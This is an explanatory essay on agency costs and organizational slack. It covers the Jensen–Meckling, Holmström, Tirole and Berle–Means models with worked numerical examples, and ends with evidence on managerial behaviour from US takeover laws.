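# Agency costs and slack: how far organizations fall short of acting as one agent

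## Principals, agents and whether an organization acts as one

A principal–agent relationship exists wherever one person or body acts on behalf of another with some discretion. Managers act for shareholders in this way, officials for legislatures, lawyers for clients, and lately AI systems for the people who give them tasks. Agents have their own aims and usually know more about their work than their principals do, so they may not do what their principals want. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs. These are studied mainly in economics, finance and law, and they bear on the older question of whether it makes sense to treat a company or a ministry as a single actor with a purpose.

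### One instruction on its way down

A hypothetical company makes pumps in three divisions, each with yearly costs of $100 million. Its shareholders want a return on their money and know little beyond the published accounts. The board, which the shareholders elect, knows what the chief executive presents to it and would rather not quarrel with him. The chief executive can compare the divisions and likes running a large company. Each division head knows where his own budget is padded and wants to keep his staff. The workers know how the machines really run and want to keep their jobs.

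Suppose a company's board tells the chief executive to cut costs by 10 percent without harming the product, and each of the three divisions could do this by saving $10 million. The chief executive exempts the division he bought last year, because he wants to keep its staff and capacity for an expansion, and passes the instruction to the other two, which could save $20 million between them. Both division heads know this, but each reports that saving more than $6 million would endanger deliveries. The chief executive cannot check, so he settles for $6 million from each. Plant managers then find $3 million of the $12 million by postponing maintenance, which will lead to repair bills later. Workers on one line know a faster way to change tools but keep it to themselves.

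Nobody refused the instruction. The lasting saving is $9 million, the accounts show $12 million, and none of the documents the board will read contains the $30 million figure.

### The basic terms

Most later work in finance starts from *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which defines an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principals) engage another (the agent) to perform a service for them and give the agent some authority to make decisions. The same party can be an agent in one relationship and a principal in another. A company's board, for example, is the agent of the shareholders and the principal of the chief executive.

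*Moral hazard*, or hidden action, is the incentive to act against the principal's interest when the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. The plant manager who postpones maintenance is responding to this incentive, because the saving appears in the accounts at once and the wear only later. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory*, a guide from Newcastle University, traces moral hazard to three conditions: the agent knows more about his own actions, he values the outcomes differently, and the contract cannot specify everything that matters. The manager's temptation would shrink if the board could see the wear, if he expected to run the same machines for twenty years, or if his contract listed every part he had to replace.

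*Adverse selection* concerns information that only one side has before the deal. For example, a candidate for chief executive who knows his last success was luck can accept a salary the board meant for a talented manager.

*Agency slack* is the room an agent has to depart from the principal's aims, and also the departures he makes. An example is the $4 million that each division head could have saved but did not. *Organizational slack* means resources beyond what the organization needs for its current output, such as a spare machine crew. The two only partly overlap. If the owners want the spare crew as insurance against a breakdown, the company has organizational slack, but keeping the crew does not depart from anyone's wishes.

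Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the principal's spending on monitoring, the agent's spending on bonding and the residual loss. Monitoring includes budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as well as observation. Bonding is what an agent spends to guarantee good conduct or to ensure compensation for bad conduct. The residual loss is the dollar value of the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. A company cannot bring the sum to zero, because preventing residual loss requires spending on supervision. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), an appraisal of Jensen's work, puts at the center of his thinking the idea that people pursue their own objectives, that the resulting conflicts impose costs, and that organizations have to manage those costs. Different forms of organization suit different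 activities partly for that reason.

### Smith, Berle and Means

Adam Smith described the problem in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that most shareholders in the joint-stock companies of his day did not claim to understand the business and accepted whatever dividend the directors thought proper. Because the directors managed "other people's money", he expected them to be less vigilant than partners are with their own, and "negligence and profusion" to follow. He thought the record supported him, since joint-stock companies in foreign trade had seldom competed successfully with private merchants unless they had a legal monopoly, and had often failed even with one.

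This was too gloomy as a forecast. Ma and Shleifer (2025) point out in *The Invention of Corporate Governance* that investors in companies run by hired managers have usually got their money back, often with a handsome return. Agency costs have not been large enough to stop the joint-stock company from dominating modern economies.

The separation of ownership from control became a distinct subject of study in the 1930s. Berle and Means (1932), in *The Divergence of Interest Between Ownership and Control*, a chapter of *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, distinguish three functions in an enterprise: having an interest in it, having power over it, and acting with respect to it. Before the industrial revolution, an owner-worker performed all three. Nineteenth-century owners kept the interest and the power but hired managers to act. In the large corporation, shareholders have lost power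 as well and keep little more than a claim on the profits.

Berle and Means then ask why those in control should run the company for the owners, and answer with an example. Suppose a controlling group holds 60 percent of the stock and makes $1 million by selling property to the company at the company's expense. As a shareholder, the group bears $600,000 of the loss, so it still gains $400,000. In general, a group that owns a fraction *s* of the stock and takes a gain *G* at equal cost to the company keeps (1 − *s*)*G*. The group keeps more of the gain when its stake is smaller, and at 1 percent it would keep $990,000.

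They also consider motives other than profit. A group in control might reinvest earnings to enlarge its own power, or keep labor standards and product quality higher than is profitable out of professional pride. Both go against the shareholders' interest, although workers or customers gain. If the group wants the prestige of success, and people measure success by profit, its interests can match the owners'.

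Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, classified the 200 largest American nonfinancial companies at the end of 1929 by who had the actual power to choose the board. He counted 44 percent of them, with 58 percent of their combined wealth, as under management control, because no shareholder had a block large enough to matter. Small investors in these companies could either not vote or sign their votes over to a committee that management had picked, so managers in effect chose their own successors. In another 21 percent, people with a small investment held control through a legal device, such as a chain of holding companies or nonvoting stock. Groups owning half or more of the stock controlled only 11 percent of the companies and 6 percent of the wealth.

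Means warned of substantial error. He had reasonably definite information for nearly two-thirds of the companies; for others he relied on newspaper reports and sometimes on general "street knowledge". He drew the line between minority and management control at roughly 20 percent of the stock. Even allowing generously for error, people with small stakes held a great deal of power. But this is evidence only of opportunity, because Means recorded who could choose the board, not how those people then ran their companies.

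Later writers also disagreed about what managers would do with the opportunity. Ma and Shleifer identify four kinds of departure in the early literature: low effort, perquisites (comforts and prestige at company expense), excessive growth, and self-dealing (diverting the company's wealth to oneself). Smith worried about low effort, while Berle and Means worried about self-dealing. The remedy depends on the kind of departure. A manager who wastes a dollar of company money on a perquisite may get only a few cents' worth of enjoyment from it, so a modest shareholding can deter him. A diverted dollar is worth a full dollar to him, so Berle and Means trusted the law rather than incentives.

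### What acting as one would mean

An organization acts as one agent if its choices fit a single consistent objective. Someone who knew the objective and the available options could then predict the choices, whichever department made them. To act as one agent, the organization must not rank options in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and its departments must trade one good against another at the same rate.

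Suppose one pump division pays $50,000 in air freight to deliver an order a day sooner, while another refuses to pay $5,000 to gain a day on an equally important order. If the company reversed both decisions, its customers would wait no longer in total and it would have $45,000 more. Owners who want profit would reverse them, and so would a chief executive who cares only about the company's size, because the $45,000 could fund some growth. No objective that treats both money and prompt delivery as good can justify this pair of choices.

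The two failures called agency costs therefore need separate treatment. In the first, the organization consistently pursues the wrong goal. For example, a chief executive sets out to maximize size, the divisions carry out his plan faithfully, and the company overpays for competitors. The owners lose, but an observer who assumed the company maximizes size instead of profit could predict what it does next. In the second, the parts of the organization pursue different goals, and what it does depends on which part had the information or the authority at the time, so only this failure stops the organization from acting as one. In Berle and Means's terms, the first failure comes from the gap between interest and power, while in the second the people who act do not share the aims of those who hold power over them.

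Both failures cost the principal money, and the divided organization does not necessarily cost more. A company that consistently pursues size may lose more of its owners' money than one whose divisions disagree too much to complete a large acquisition.

Before agency theory took shape, economists had separate theories of the firm as a single agent and as a group of people with conflicting goals. Gindis (2020), in *On the origins, meaning and influence of Jensen and Meckling's definition*, describes both. Managerial theories still treated the firm as a single maximizer but changed what it maximized. In 1959, for example, William Baumol proposed sales revenue. The behavioral theory that Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963 described the firm as a coalition of individuals and groups with conflicting goals who look for satisfactory solutions rather than the best ones.

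Jensen and Meckling rejected the idea of the firm as a single maximizer. "The firm is not an individual", they wrote, arguing that it behaves like a market, whose outcomes balance many people's conflicting aims, and that nobody attributes motives to the wheat market. In a later account that Gindis quotes, Jensen said the two had set out to defend the view that executives should serve stockholders. But they found they could not describe real firms as maximizing profit, because the chance that self-interested people at every level would together do so was "close to zero".

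Comparing an organization to a market can also mislead, because a chief executive can overrule or dismiss a division head, while no one has that authority over the wheat market. Gindis notes that Jensen himself accepted in 1983 that treating the firm as a profit-maximizing individual is a useful abstraction for some questions, such as how an industry's output responds to a change in price. Unity is therefore a matter of degree, and an organization can be close enough to a single agent for some purposes but not for others.

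Most real cases mix the two failures. Of the $21 million missing at the pump company, $10 million went to expansion the chief executive wanted, $8 million to the division heads' reserves and $3 million to postponed maintenance. The chief executive would have liked to have the last two sums himself. The owners could not tell from the total how much had gone to each.

### Why slack is hard to measure

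The owners could not even see the total. Let *V* be the value that the principal actually receives from the agent's decisions and *V\** the value that the best decisions would have produced. With *M* for monitoring costs and *B* for bonding costs,

agency cost = *M* + *B* + (*V\** − *V*).

Some of *M* and *B* appears in the accounts, such as audit fees, and *V* appears after some delay. *V\** does not appear, because it would have resulted from decisions that nobody made. A profit of $12 million may be a poor result given a rich opportunity or an excellent one given a bad year, and the agent whose conduct is in question is the person best placed to know which.

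Estimates of slack also depend on the benchmark. Every organization has slack compared with one that could be supervised at no cost. Jensen and Meckling insist that a manager's failure to maximize the firm's value can still be efficient, because closing the gap may cost more than the value it would recover. Owners or voters could hope to recover only the smaller amount by which their organization falls short of what the best available monitoring and contracts would achieve, and that amount is even harder to observe.

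Researchers therefore look for something that can stand in for *V\**. Each kind of evidence offers a different substitute.

| Evidence | Stand-in for the unseen best result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in takeover law | Similar firms that the law did not reach | Shows the effect of one kind of pressure, not all slack |
| Plant records | The best plants making the same product | Laggards may lack knowledge rather than will |
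| Company accounts and share prices | The investment that a firm's prospects would justify | Outsiders judge those prospects poorly |
| Internal budgets | The allocation that the divisions' prospects would justify | Few companies open their books |
| Executives' careers | The same firm under another executive, or the same executive elsewhere | Boards pick executives to fit the firm's situation |
| Changes of ownership | The same assets under new owners | Buyers choose their targets |
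| Pay contracts | The contract that an independent board would write | Theorists disagree on what that contract is |
| Government records | Other offices doing the same job or buying the same goods | Many public goals have no price |
| Planned-economy archives | What managers admitted in private, against what they told the planners | The surviving papers may not be typical |
| Experiments | A best result that the experimenter sets and therefore knows | Small stakes and artificial tasks |

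Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because governance, pay and ownership change together and for reasons connected with performance. Ma and Shleifer trace the growth of buyouts and incentive pay after Jensen and Meckling's paper, but say they cannot establish causality.

Most of these comparisons yield a single gap between actual and possible results, which can come from a wrong goal or a divided organization. To tell these causes apart, a researcher needs evidence from inside the organization, such as what each division asked for and received, what subordinates knew but did not report, or whether two departments under the same chief executive paid very different prices for the same thing.

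## Formal models of agency costs

The earliest formal models of agency costs had only one manager. Such a model can describe an organization that consistently pursues the wrong goal, but not one whose parts pursue different goals. Later economists added more people, first as members of a team and then as supervisors between a principal and the workers.

### The founder who sells shares

Jensen and Meckling begin with a founder who manages a firm and owns all of it. He spends some of the firm's money on things he enjoys, such as a handsome office, a larger computer than the work needs, or supplies bought from friends. As sole owner, he bears the full cost of these perquisites, so he stops when the last dollar spent gives him a dollar's worth of enjoyment. If he owned 95 percent of the stock, he would keep spending until the last dollar gave him only 95 cents' worth.

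Suppose the firm is worth 1,000 before perquisites, and the founder values perquisites costing *F* at 20√*F*. His marginal benefit is then 10/√*F*. As sole owner he bears the full cost of 1 per unit, so he chooses *F* = 100, where the marginal benefit is also 1. The firm is then worth 900 and his benefit is 200, for a total of 1,100.

If the founder sells half the shares, the buyers bear half the cost of his perquisites, so he sets 10/√*F* equal to 0.5 and takes *F* = 400. The firm is worth 600 and his benefit is 400, so the total falls to 1,000. Buyers who expected him to behave as before would pay 450 for their half, but buyers who foresee the change pay only the 300 it is worth. The founder then has 300 in cash, shares worth 300 and a benefit of 400, which leaves him 100 worse off than before the sale.

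Jensen and Meckling prove in general that if buyers predict the manager's conduct correctly on average, the seller's wealth falls by the whole decline in the firm's value. Here that decline is 300, which they call the gross agency cost. The founder's extra perquisites are worth 200 to him, so his net loss is 100. He will sell only if he has a use for the cash that makes up for this loss, such as a profitable investment he could not otherwise afford.

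The founder has a reason to invite supervision because he bears the loss. Suppose an ordinary audit costing 30 would limit perquisites to 196, and a strict audit costing 80 would limit them to 100. Buyers lower their offers to account for the cost of the audit.

| Arrangement | Perquisites | Audit cost | Value of the firm | Founder's benefit | Founder's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sole owner | 100 | 0 | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
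| Half sold, no audit | 400 | 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Half sold, ordinary audit | 196 | 30 | 774 | 280 | 1,054 |
| Half sold, strict audit | 100 | 80 | 820 | 200 | 1,020 |

The founder prefers the ordinary audit, which cuts his loss from 100 to 46. It makes no difference to him whether the shareholders pay the auditor (monitoring) or he does (bonding), because the share price passes the cost to him either way. But the audit may cost less if he provides it, since he already collects most of the figures for his own use. Jensen and Meckling suggest this is why managers voluntarily supply accounts and hire independent auditors to check them.

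The result covers only losses that buyers foresee when they buy. If managers later find a new way to spend the firm's money, whoever holds the shares then bears the loss. Jensen and Meckling also thought the most important conflict was probably over effort rather than perquisites. In their account, a manager has less reason to look for profitable new ventures as his stake falls, and he may avoid them to spare himself the trouble of learning a new technology.

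### Borrowing instead of selling shares

A founder could avoid these losses by keeping all the shares and borrowing the money. Jensen and Meckling therefore ask why no large firms are financed almost entirely by debt, with only a tiny investment by the owner. They answer that nobody would lend $100 million to a firm in which the owner had put $10,000, because he would gamble with the money.

Suppose an owner will owe lenders 100 at the end of the year and can choose between two projects. One yields 120 for certain. The other yields 200 or nothing with equal chances, so it is worth 100 on average. With the safe project, the lenders receive 100 and the owner keeps 20. With the gamble, each side receives 100 half the time, or 50 on average. The owner therefore gains 30 by gambling, but the lenders lose 50, so the two sides together lose 20.

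Lenders who foresee this will lend only 50 in return for a promise of 100 (leaving interest aside). The owner then has 50 from the loan and an expected 50 from the project, instead of the 120 he would have had if he could have committed himself to the safe project. As with shares, the person who raises the money bears the loss.

Lenders can limit the danger with covenants, clauses in the loan contract that restrict such things as dividends and further borrowing. Covenants that removed it entirely would have to cover so many decisions that the lenders would practically be running the firm. Bankruptcy also adds legal costs. In a study of 11 railroad bankruptcies that Jensen and Meckling cite, these averaged only 2.5 percent of the firm's value three years before bankruptcy, but that figure leaves out lost management time and lost customers. A company that buys a large computer, for example,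 depends on the maker for repairs and software, so it will hesitate to buy from one that may fail.

The agency costs of debt rise as a firm borrows more, and those of outside shares rise as the manager's own fraction shrinks, so most firms use both. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* treats this explanation as the paper's seminal contribution, since earlier theories could not explain why firms borrowed when debt brought no tax advantage. In his later free cash flow theory, Jensen gave debt a more favorable role, as a way to make managers pay out spare cash.

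### Bonuses and risk

The same conflict arises in a simpler form when an employee owns no shares. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) identifies two cases in which it causes no loss. If the principal can verify what the agent does, a fixed wage for doing the right thing is enough. If the agent does not mind risk, he can rent the business for a fixed fee and keep whatever it earns. When neither condition holds, stronger incentives expose the agent to more risk, and the principal must compensate him for bearing it.

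The standard model puts numbers on this trade-off. Output is the agent's effort *e* plus random noise with variance *σ*². Effort costs the agent *e*²/2. His pay is a fixed sum plus a share *b* of output. If *r* measures his dislike of risk, the uncertainty in his pay costs him the equivalent of *rb*²*σ*²/2 in money. (This formula assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution and that his dislike of risk does not change with his wealth.)

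An extra unit of effort brings the agent *b* and costs him *e*, so he chooses *e* = *b*. The two sides together then have

joint surplus = *b* − *b*²/2 − *rb*²*σ*²/2.

The fixed sum decides how they divide this surplus but does not change its size. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best bonus share,

*b* = 1/(1 + *rσ*²).

With *r* = 2 and *σ*² = 0.5, the best share is 1/2. Expected output is 0.5, effort costs 0.125 and risk costs 0.125, which leaves a surplus of 0.25. If the principal could observe effort, he would ask for *e* = 1 in return for a fixed wage, and the surplus would be 0.5. The principal and agent therefore lose half the possible surplus because effort is hidden.

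They can recover some of this by measuring better. Suppose half of the noise comes from swings in demand that hit every firm in the industry, and the principal can remove it by comparing the agent with his counterparts at other firms. The variance falls to 0.25, the best bonus share rises to 2/3, and the surplus rises to 1/3. The gain comes entirely from information. Holmström (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, concludes that "competition per se is worthless" and that rivalry between agents helps only because it reveals something about what each of them did.

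### Why a loss need not be waste

If the principal let this agent keep all the output he produces (*b* = 1), his effort would double, from half the efficient level to the efficient level. But the surplus would fall from 0.25 to zero, because his effort would cost 0.5 and the risk he bears would cost another 0.5.

This illustrates Jensen and Meckling's point that closing a gap can cost more than it recovers. They compare calling such a gap waste to calling the world inefficient because iron ore is not free. Following the economist Harold Demsetz, they call this mistake the "Nirvana" form of analysis. To show waste, a critic needs a feasible arrangement that would do better after counting its own costs. A higher share value is not enough to show this. In the founder's case, the strict audit gives the highest value with outside owners, 820, but the ordinary audit leaves the founder 34 better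 off and the buyers no worse off, because they pay a fair price either way.

The argument does not show that existing arrangements are efficient. It applies to the founder because he chooses the arrangement and bears the cost if it is a bad one. A manager whom the board hires fifty years later may influence his own supervision while bearing little of the cost. Jensen and Meckling reply that anyone who claims to know a better arrangement must explain why it has not replaced the present one. This is a fair challenge, but one possible answer is that the people who would have to adopt it benefit from the present one. A positive residual loss is therefore weak evidence of waste, but an arrangement's survival is also weak evidence that it is the best available. Jensen and Meckling themselves note that a company with high agency costs can survive competition if its rivals' costs are at least as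 high.

### Teams

So far only one person's conduct has been in question. When several people produce something together, losses can arise even without noise or risk.

Suppose ten people's output is the sum of their efforts, and effort *e* costs each of them *e*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which gives an output of 10, total costs of 5 and a surplus of 5. If they share output equally, a member who adds one unit of output receives only a tenth of it (1/*n* in a team of *n*), so each chooses an effort of 0.1. Output is then 1, total costs are 0.05 and the surplus is 0.95, so the team loses more than four-fifths of the possible surplus. The team fails to act as one agent even though every member would prefer that all ten work at the efficient level.

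Holmström (1982) proved that no other way of dividing the output would solve this if members can observe only total output. No rule that divides exactly what the team produces makes efficient effort an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no member gains by changing his own effort. Border's notes *Moral hazard in teams* (2004) give a full proof. The idea is that at the efficient point, a member who lets output fall by a dollar saves about a dollar's worth of effort, so his pay must fall by at least a dollar to deter him. But nobody knows who slacked, so all ten members must lose a dollar each. The rule would have to take $10 from the team when output has fallen by only $1, and a rule that hands out the whole output cannot do this.

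The problem disappears if money can leave the team. For example, an outside owner could pay each member 0.9 when output reaches 10 and nothing when it falls short. A member who works at the efficient level keeps 0.4 after the cost of his effort, and one who slacks gets nothing. On this reasoning, an owner who does no work is useful because he can collect what the members forfeit.

Such an owner is hard to rely on, however. He keeps 1 when the team succeeds but all of the output when it falls short, so he could profit by paying one member 2 to slack a little and bring output down to 9.9. A team without an owner would have to destroy its output after a shortfall, but its members would rather share it. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which nobody works, because each member expects the others to do nothing and reaching the target alone isn't worth the effort.

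Two later results narrow the theorem. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that members who dislike risk can sometimes reach efficient effort under a "massacre" contract, in which all members but one suffer when output is low. The money stays in the team, but the likely penalty matters more to each member than the chance of being the one who escapes. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, shows that when output has several measurable dimensions, exact division can generally work if the number of separate effort choices in the team, divided by *n* − 1, is smaller than the number of output measures. For ten people with one choice each, the ratio is 10/9, so two measures would be enough, whereas Holmström's single measure is always too few. The theorem therefore applies mainly to groups that know only one total.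 It has since been the basis of an experiment with AI agents.

### Several tasks

Most jobs include some work that is easy to measure and some that is not. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask principal–agent analyses*, discuss the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in favor of the tested skills. In the standard model a bonus affects only how hard the agent works, but when he has several tasks it also affects how he divides his attention among them.

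Holmström and Milgrom's central example is a contractor who renovates a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose he is willing to work eight hours a day for a fixed wage and does not mind how he divides them. Suppose also that the value of a day's work is the hours he spends on care multiplied by the hours he spends on speed. If he spends four hours on each, as the homeowner asks, the value is 16. If the homeowner then adds even a small bonus for finishing early, he earns more for every hour he moves from care to speed, so he moves all four and the value falls to zero.

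Holmström and Milgrom prove that in a case like this the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor does not mind risk. This extreme result depends on assuming that the two kinds of work tire him equally and that the job is worthless without care. More generally, they find that a bonus for one task becomes less desirable as the other tasks competing for the agent's time become harder to measure. They also mention a rival explanation for the lack of deadline clauses in home renovation, that homeowners often change the design halfway and so void the deadline.

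By the same reasoning, a larger bonus for cutting costs would have led the plant managers at the pump company to postpone more maintenance.

An owner can also sell or lease the machines to the people who run them, so that they bear the loss from wear, and then tie their pay closely to output. Holmström and Milgrom use this to explain why independent contractors usually face stronger incentives than employees. Another option is to restrict what employees do. A salesperson on commission needs fewer rules about private business during working hours than an official on a fixed wage, because the salesperson loses money with each hour away from customers. The owner can also put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, then pay a strong bonus in the first without drawing attention away from the second. Weak bonuses and strict rules may therefore be a sensible response to poor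 measurement, even though they look much like slack from outside.

### Supervisors who side with workers

A principal who cannot watch the workers may hire a supervisor who can. In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985; published version 1986), Tirole asks when this helps. In his example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor tests a sample and reports how many are faulty, but he can understate the number.

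If the principal can see every payment inside the firm, he can solve the problem by paying the supervisor a constant wage, so that the supervisor gains nothing by lying, and basing the worker's pay on the supervisor's report. He then knows as much as if he had tested the pieces himself.

The outcome changes when the worker can secretly reward the supervisor. If a bad report would cost the worker $100, he can offer the supervisor $40 for a good one, and both are better off. The principal cannot prevent this by raising their combined pay for each fault reported, because the worker and supervisor would then profit from bad work. In Tirole's example, the reports become worthless however much the principal pays for them, and the principal would do better without a supervisor.

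Tirole notes that the complete failure is special to this example. If the principal also sees something related to quality, such as later customer complaints, he can tie the supervisor's pay to that. There is also no loss if the supervisor does not mind risk, because he can take the whole profit in return for a fixed payment to the principal, and then gains nothing from covering up faults. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a different bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor to stop monitoring.

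The secret reward is usually something other than money, such as a favor. Tirole's evidence for such bargains comes mainly from the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that managers had great difficulty getting information about the shops from foremen, who mostly sided with their employees, and that technical engineers protected the privileges of their maintenance workers. These observations fit the model, but a foreman may also protect his workers out of sympathy, without any bargain.

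Unlike the firm whose founder takes perquisites, this organization has parts that work toward different ends. Its principal may be entirely faithful to the owners and still act on false reports. Tirole derives several common features of large organizations from the danger that supervisors and their subordinates will make secret bargains. Long relationships make these bargains easier to keep, so principals have a reason to rotate civil servants and hire outside consultants. Principals may also prefer impersonal rules to a supervisor's judgment, even though the supervisor knows more, because a rule leaves him less to offer in a bargain.

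### Miller's objection

All these models assume that people act in their own interest, and most also assume that the principal keeps his word. In *Managerial Dilemmas* (1992), the political scientist Gary Miller uses economists' own methods to argue that no incentive system based on self-interest can discipline everyone in a hierarchy, including superiors. He concludes that firms do better when managers can inspire employees to cooperate beyond their immediate interest.

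In *Vertical dilemmas*, a chapter of the book, he applies this to piece rates, which pay workers for each item they make. Suppose a worker earns $1 per part, makes 100 parts a day, and discovers a method that would let him make 130. If he uses it, he earns $130 a day, but the manager sees how fast the work can go. The manager can then cut the rate to 80 cents, so the worker gets only $104 for 130 parts. A worker who expects this keeps the method to himself, as the workers at the pump company did. Both sides would gain from high output at the old rate, but each has a reason to abandon that arrangement, so they settle for moderate pay and moderate effort. A better piece-rate formula does not help, because the worker doubts that the company will stick to it.

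Incentive theorists have responded by widening their models. Holmström describes his career as a move from narrow pay for performance to a view in which firms combine many instruments, many of them nonfinancial. The model he built with Milgrom already assumes that people enjoy working up to a point and will follow the principal's wishes when they lose nothing by it. Rotemberg and Saloner (1993), in *Leadership Style and Incentives*, add leadership to a formal model. They assume that contracts cannot cover everything, so a subordinate has to guess how his superior will treat him later. A leader known to care about his employees can credibly make promises that a more selfish one could not, and shareholders can gain from this, depending on the firm's environment.

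This reply accepts much of Miller's point. When contracts are incomplete, people's expectations of their superiors affect their work, and two firms with identical pay schemes can perform differently. The remaining disagreement is about whether loyalty is a separate motive or a sensible response to a superior's reputation. Slack is hard to measure in either case. A company that keeps staff on through a bad year may be gaining cooperation that no contract could secure, or its managers may be avoiding an unpleasant decision, and the wage bill is the same in both cases.

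## What managers want: the theories and the test from takeover laws

The founder's taste for handsome offices in Jensen and Meckling's model and the agent's dislike of effort in the standard bonus model are both assumptions. To predict what a company will do when its owners have little control over it, one has to know what its managers actually want. Economists proposed several answers long before anyone could test them, all of which treat the company as a single actor with the wrong goal.

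### Sales, growth and staff

William Baumol's managers, who maximize sales revenue, care about profit only as far as they must to satisfy shareholders. If *R* is revenue, *C* is cost and *m* is the lowest profit that shareholders will tolerate, the manager chooses output *q* to

maximize *R*(*q*) subject to *R*(*q*) − *C*(*q*) ≥ *m*.

Suppose a firm can sell *q* units at a price of 100 − *q* and spends 40 to make each one. Its profit is highest at 30 units, where it earns 900 on revenue of 2,100. A manager who has to earn a profit of only 800 makes 40 units and raises revenue to 2,400. If pressure from shareholders weakens and he has to earn only 500, he makes 50 units, and revenue reaches its peak of 2,500. Weaker pressure makes this firm larger and less profitable.

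Robin Marris (1964) thought that managers want growth. They can speed it up by launching products and entering markets faster, but beyond some point this lowers the value of the shares. If the shares become cheap enough relative to the firm's assets, a raider (an outsider who buys control against the managers' wishes) can profit by taking over the firm and replacing them. With *g* for the growth rate, *v*(*g*) for the ratio of share value to asset value, and *v*₀ for the ratio below which a takeover pays, the manager's problem is to

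maximize *g* subject to *v*(*g*) ≥ *v*₀.

A law that makes takeovers more expensive lowers *v*₀, so managers should respond by growing faster.

Oliver Williamson, also in 1964, assumed that managers like to spend on staff (*S*), perquisites (*M*) and investment projects of their own choosing (*I*). In his model, they maximize a utility function *U*(*S*, *M*, *I*) while reporting at least the minimum profit *m*. A large staff brings a manager status and often a higher salary. When *m* falls, managers spend more on all three, but much of the money may go to headquarters, so the firm's sales need not rise.

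### Quiet and safety

The British economist John Hicks remarked in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". In the modern version of this idea, managers avoid hard decisions and conflict as well as long hours. Suppose a decision would add *D* to the firm's value and lower the chance of a takeover by *p*. A manager who owns a fraction *s* of the stock, whose job is worth *J* to him, and who would pay *k* to avoid the trouble will make the decision only if

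*sD* + *pJ* > *k*.

Suppose closing an old plant would add $2 million to the firm's value, and the chief executive owns 1 percent of the stock. He gains $20,000 on his shares. Closing the plant also lowers the chance of a hostile takeover by 4 percentage points, which is worth $40,000 to him if his job is worth $1 million. His total gain of $60,000 exceeds the $50,000 he would pay to avoid the layoffs and a quarrel with the union, so he closes the plant. If a new law means that closing it lowers the takeover risk by only 1 point, his gain drops to $30,000 and the plant stays open. The same reasoning applies to building a new plant, so weaker takeover pressure should lead him to close fewer old plants and build fewer new ones.

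A manager may also want safety. Shareholders who own stock in many companies can bear the failure of one, but the manager has only one job. Suppose a project has equal chances of gaining $30 million and losing $10 million, so it is worth $10 million on average. A chief executive who owns 1 percent of the stock expects to gain $100,000 from the project. But if failure carries a 30 percent chance of losing a job worth $1 million to him, he also expects to lose $150,000, so he turns the project down. He may work hard to reduce risk, for example by buying an unrelated business with steady earnings. When shareholders have less power to remove him, he can take more of these precautions at their expense. In principle, a more secure job could instead lead him to take more risk, because he has less to fear from a failed project.

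### Laws that bind by charter

Between 1985 and 1991, 30 US states passed business combination laws, which changed the outside pressure on managers. This change makes it possible to separate cause from effect. The laws imposed a delay of three to five years on mergers, asset sales and certain other deals between a company and a new large shareholder, unless the board gave its approval before the shareholder crossed a set ownership threshold. Raiders in the 1980s often borrowed heavily and planned to repay the debt by selling parts of the company, so the delay could make a takeover impossible to finance.

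A state's corporate law binds the companies incorporated there, wherever they operate. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, explain the advantage with two plants in New York, one belonging to a company incorporated in Delaware and the other to a company incorporated in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, both plants faced the same local economy, but only the first had newly protected managers. If wages then rose by 5 percent in the first plant and 4 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the law would be 1 percent. This method is called difference-in-differences. In the full version,

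outcome = plant effect + year effect + *r* × (average outcome in the same state and year) + *d* × *BC*,

where *BC* is 1 if the plant's owner is under a business combination law and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the effect of the law. (The formula leaves out a few further controls.)

Bertrand and Mullainathan address the possibility that legislators passed the laws because companies incorporated in their state were already in trouble. They cite research by the legal scholar Roberta Romano, who found that the pressure for a law usually came from a single company that feared a takeover. Arizona's law was known as the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the bus company had practically written it.

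The evidence that the laws stopped many takeovers was mixed. Bertrand and Mullainathan review one earlier study that found a 48 percent smaller rise in takeover attempts in states with such laws, and another that found little effect on the number of attempts. Investors seemed to take the laws seriously, since share prices fell by about half a percent on average when the press first reported a business combination law.

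### Fewer openings and fewer closures

Bertrand and Mullainathan linked confidential census records of manufacturing plants to the accounts of about 1,000 companies, giving 224,188 yearly observations of plants from 1976 to 1995. They used a separate census of headquarters and other support offices for office workers. The last column of the table below divides each estimate by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a ratio of about 2 or more as evidence of a real effect.

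| Outcome | Usual level | Change under a law | Estimate ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wage | $7.60 | +1.3% | 2.6 |
| Office workers' wage | – | about +4% | 2.9 to 3.4 |
| Office employment | – | about +10% | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| Yearly chance that a firm closes or sells a plant | 9% | −2.5 points | 8 |
| Yearly chance that a firm builds or buys a plant | 6 to 7% | −1.9 points | 5 |
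| Plant's productivity rank in its industry | – | −1.3 percentiles | 2.6 |
| Return on capital | 21% | −0.8 points | 2.0 |

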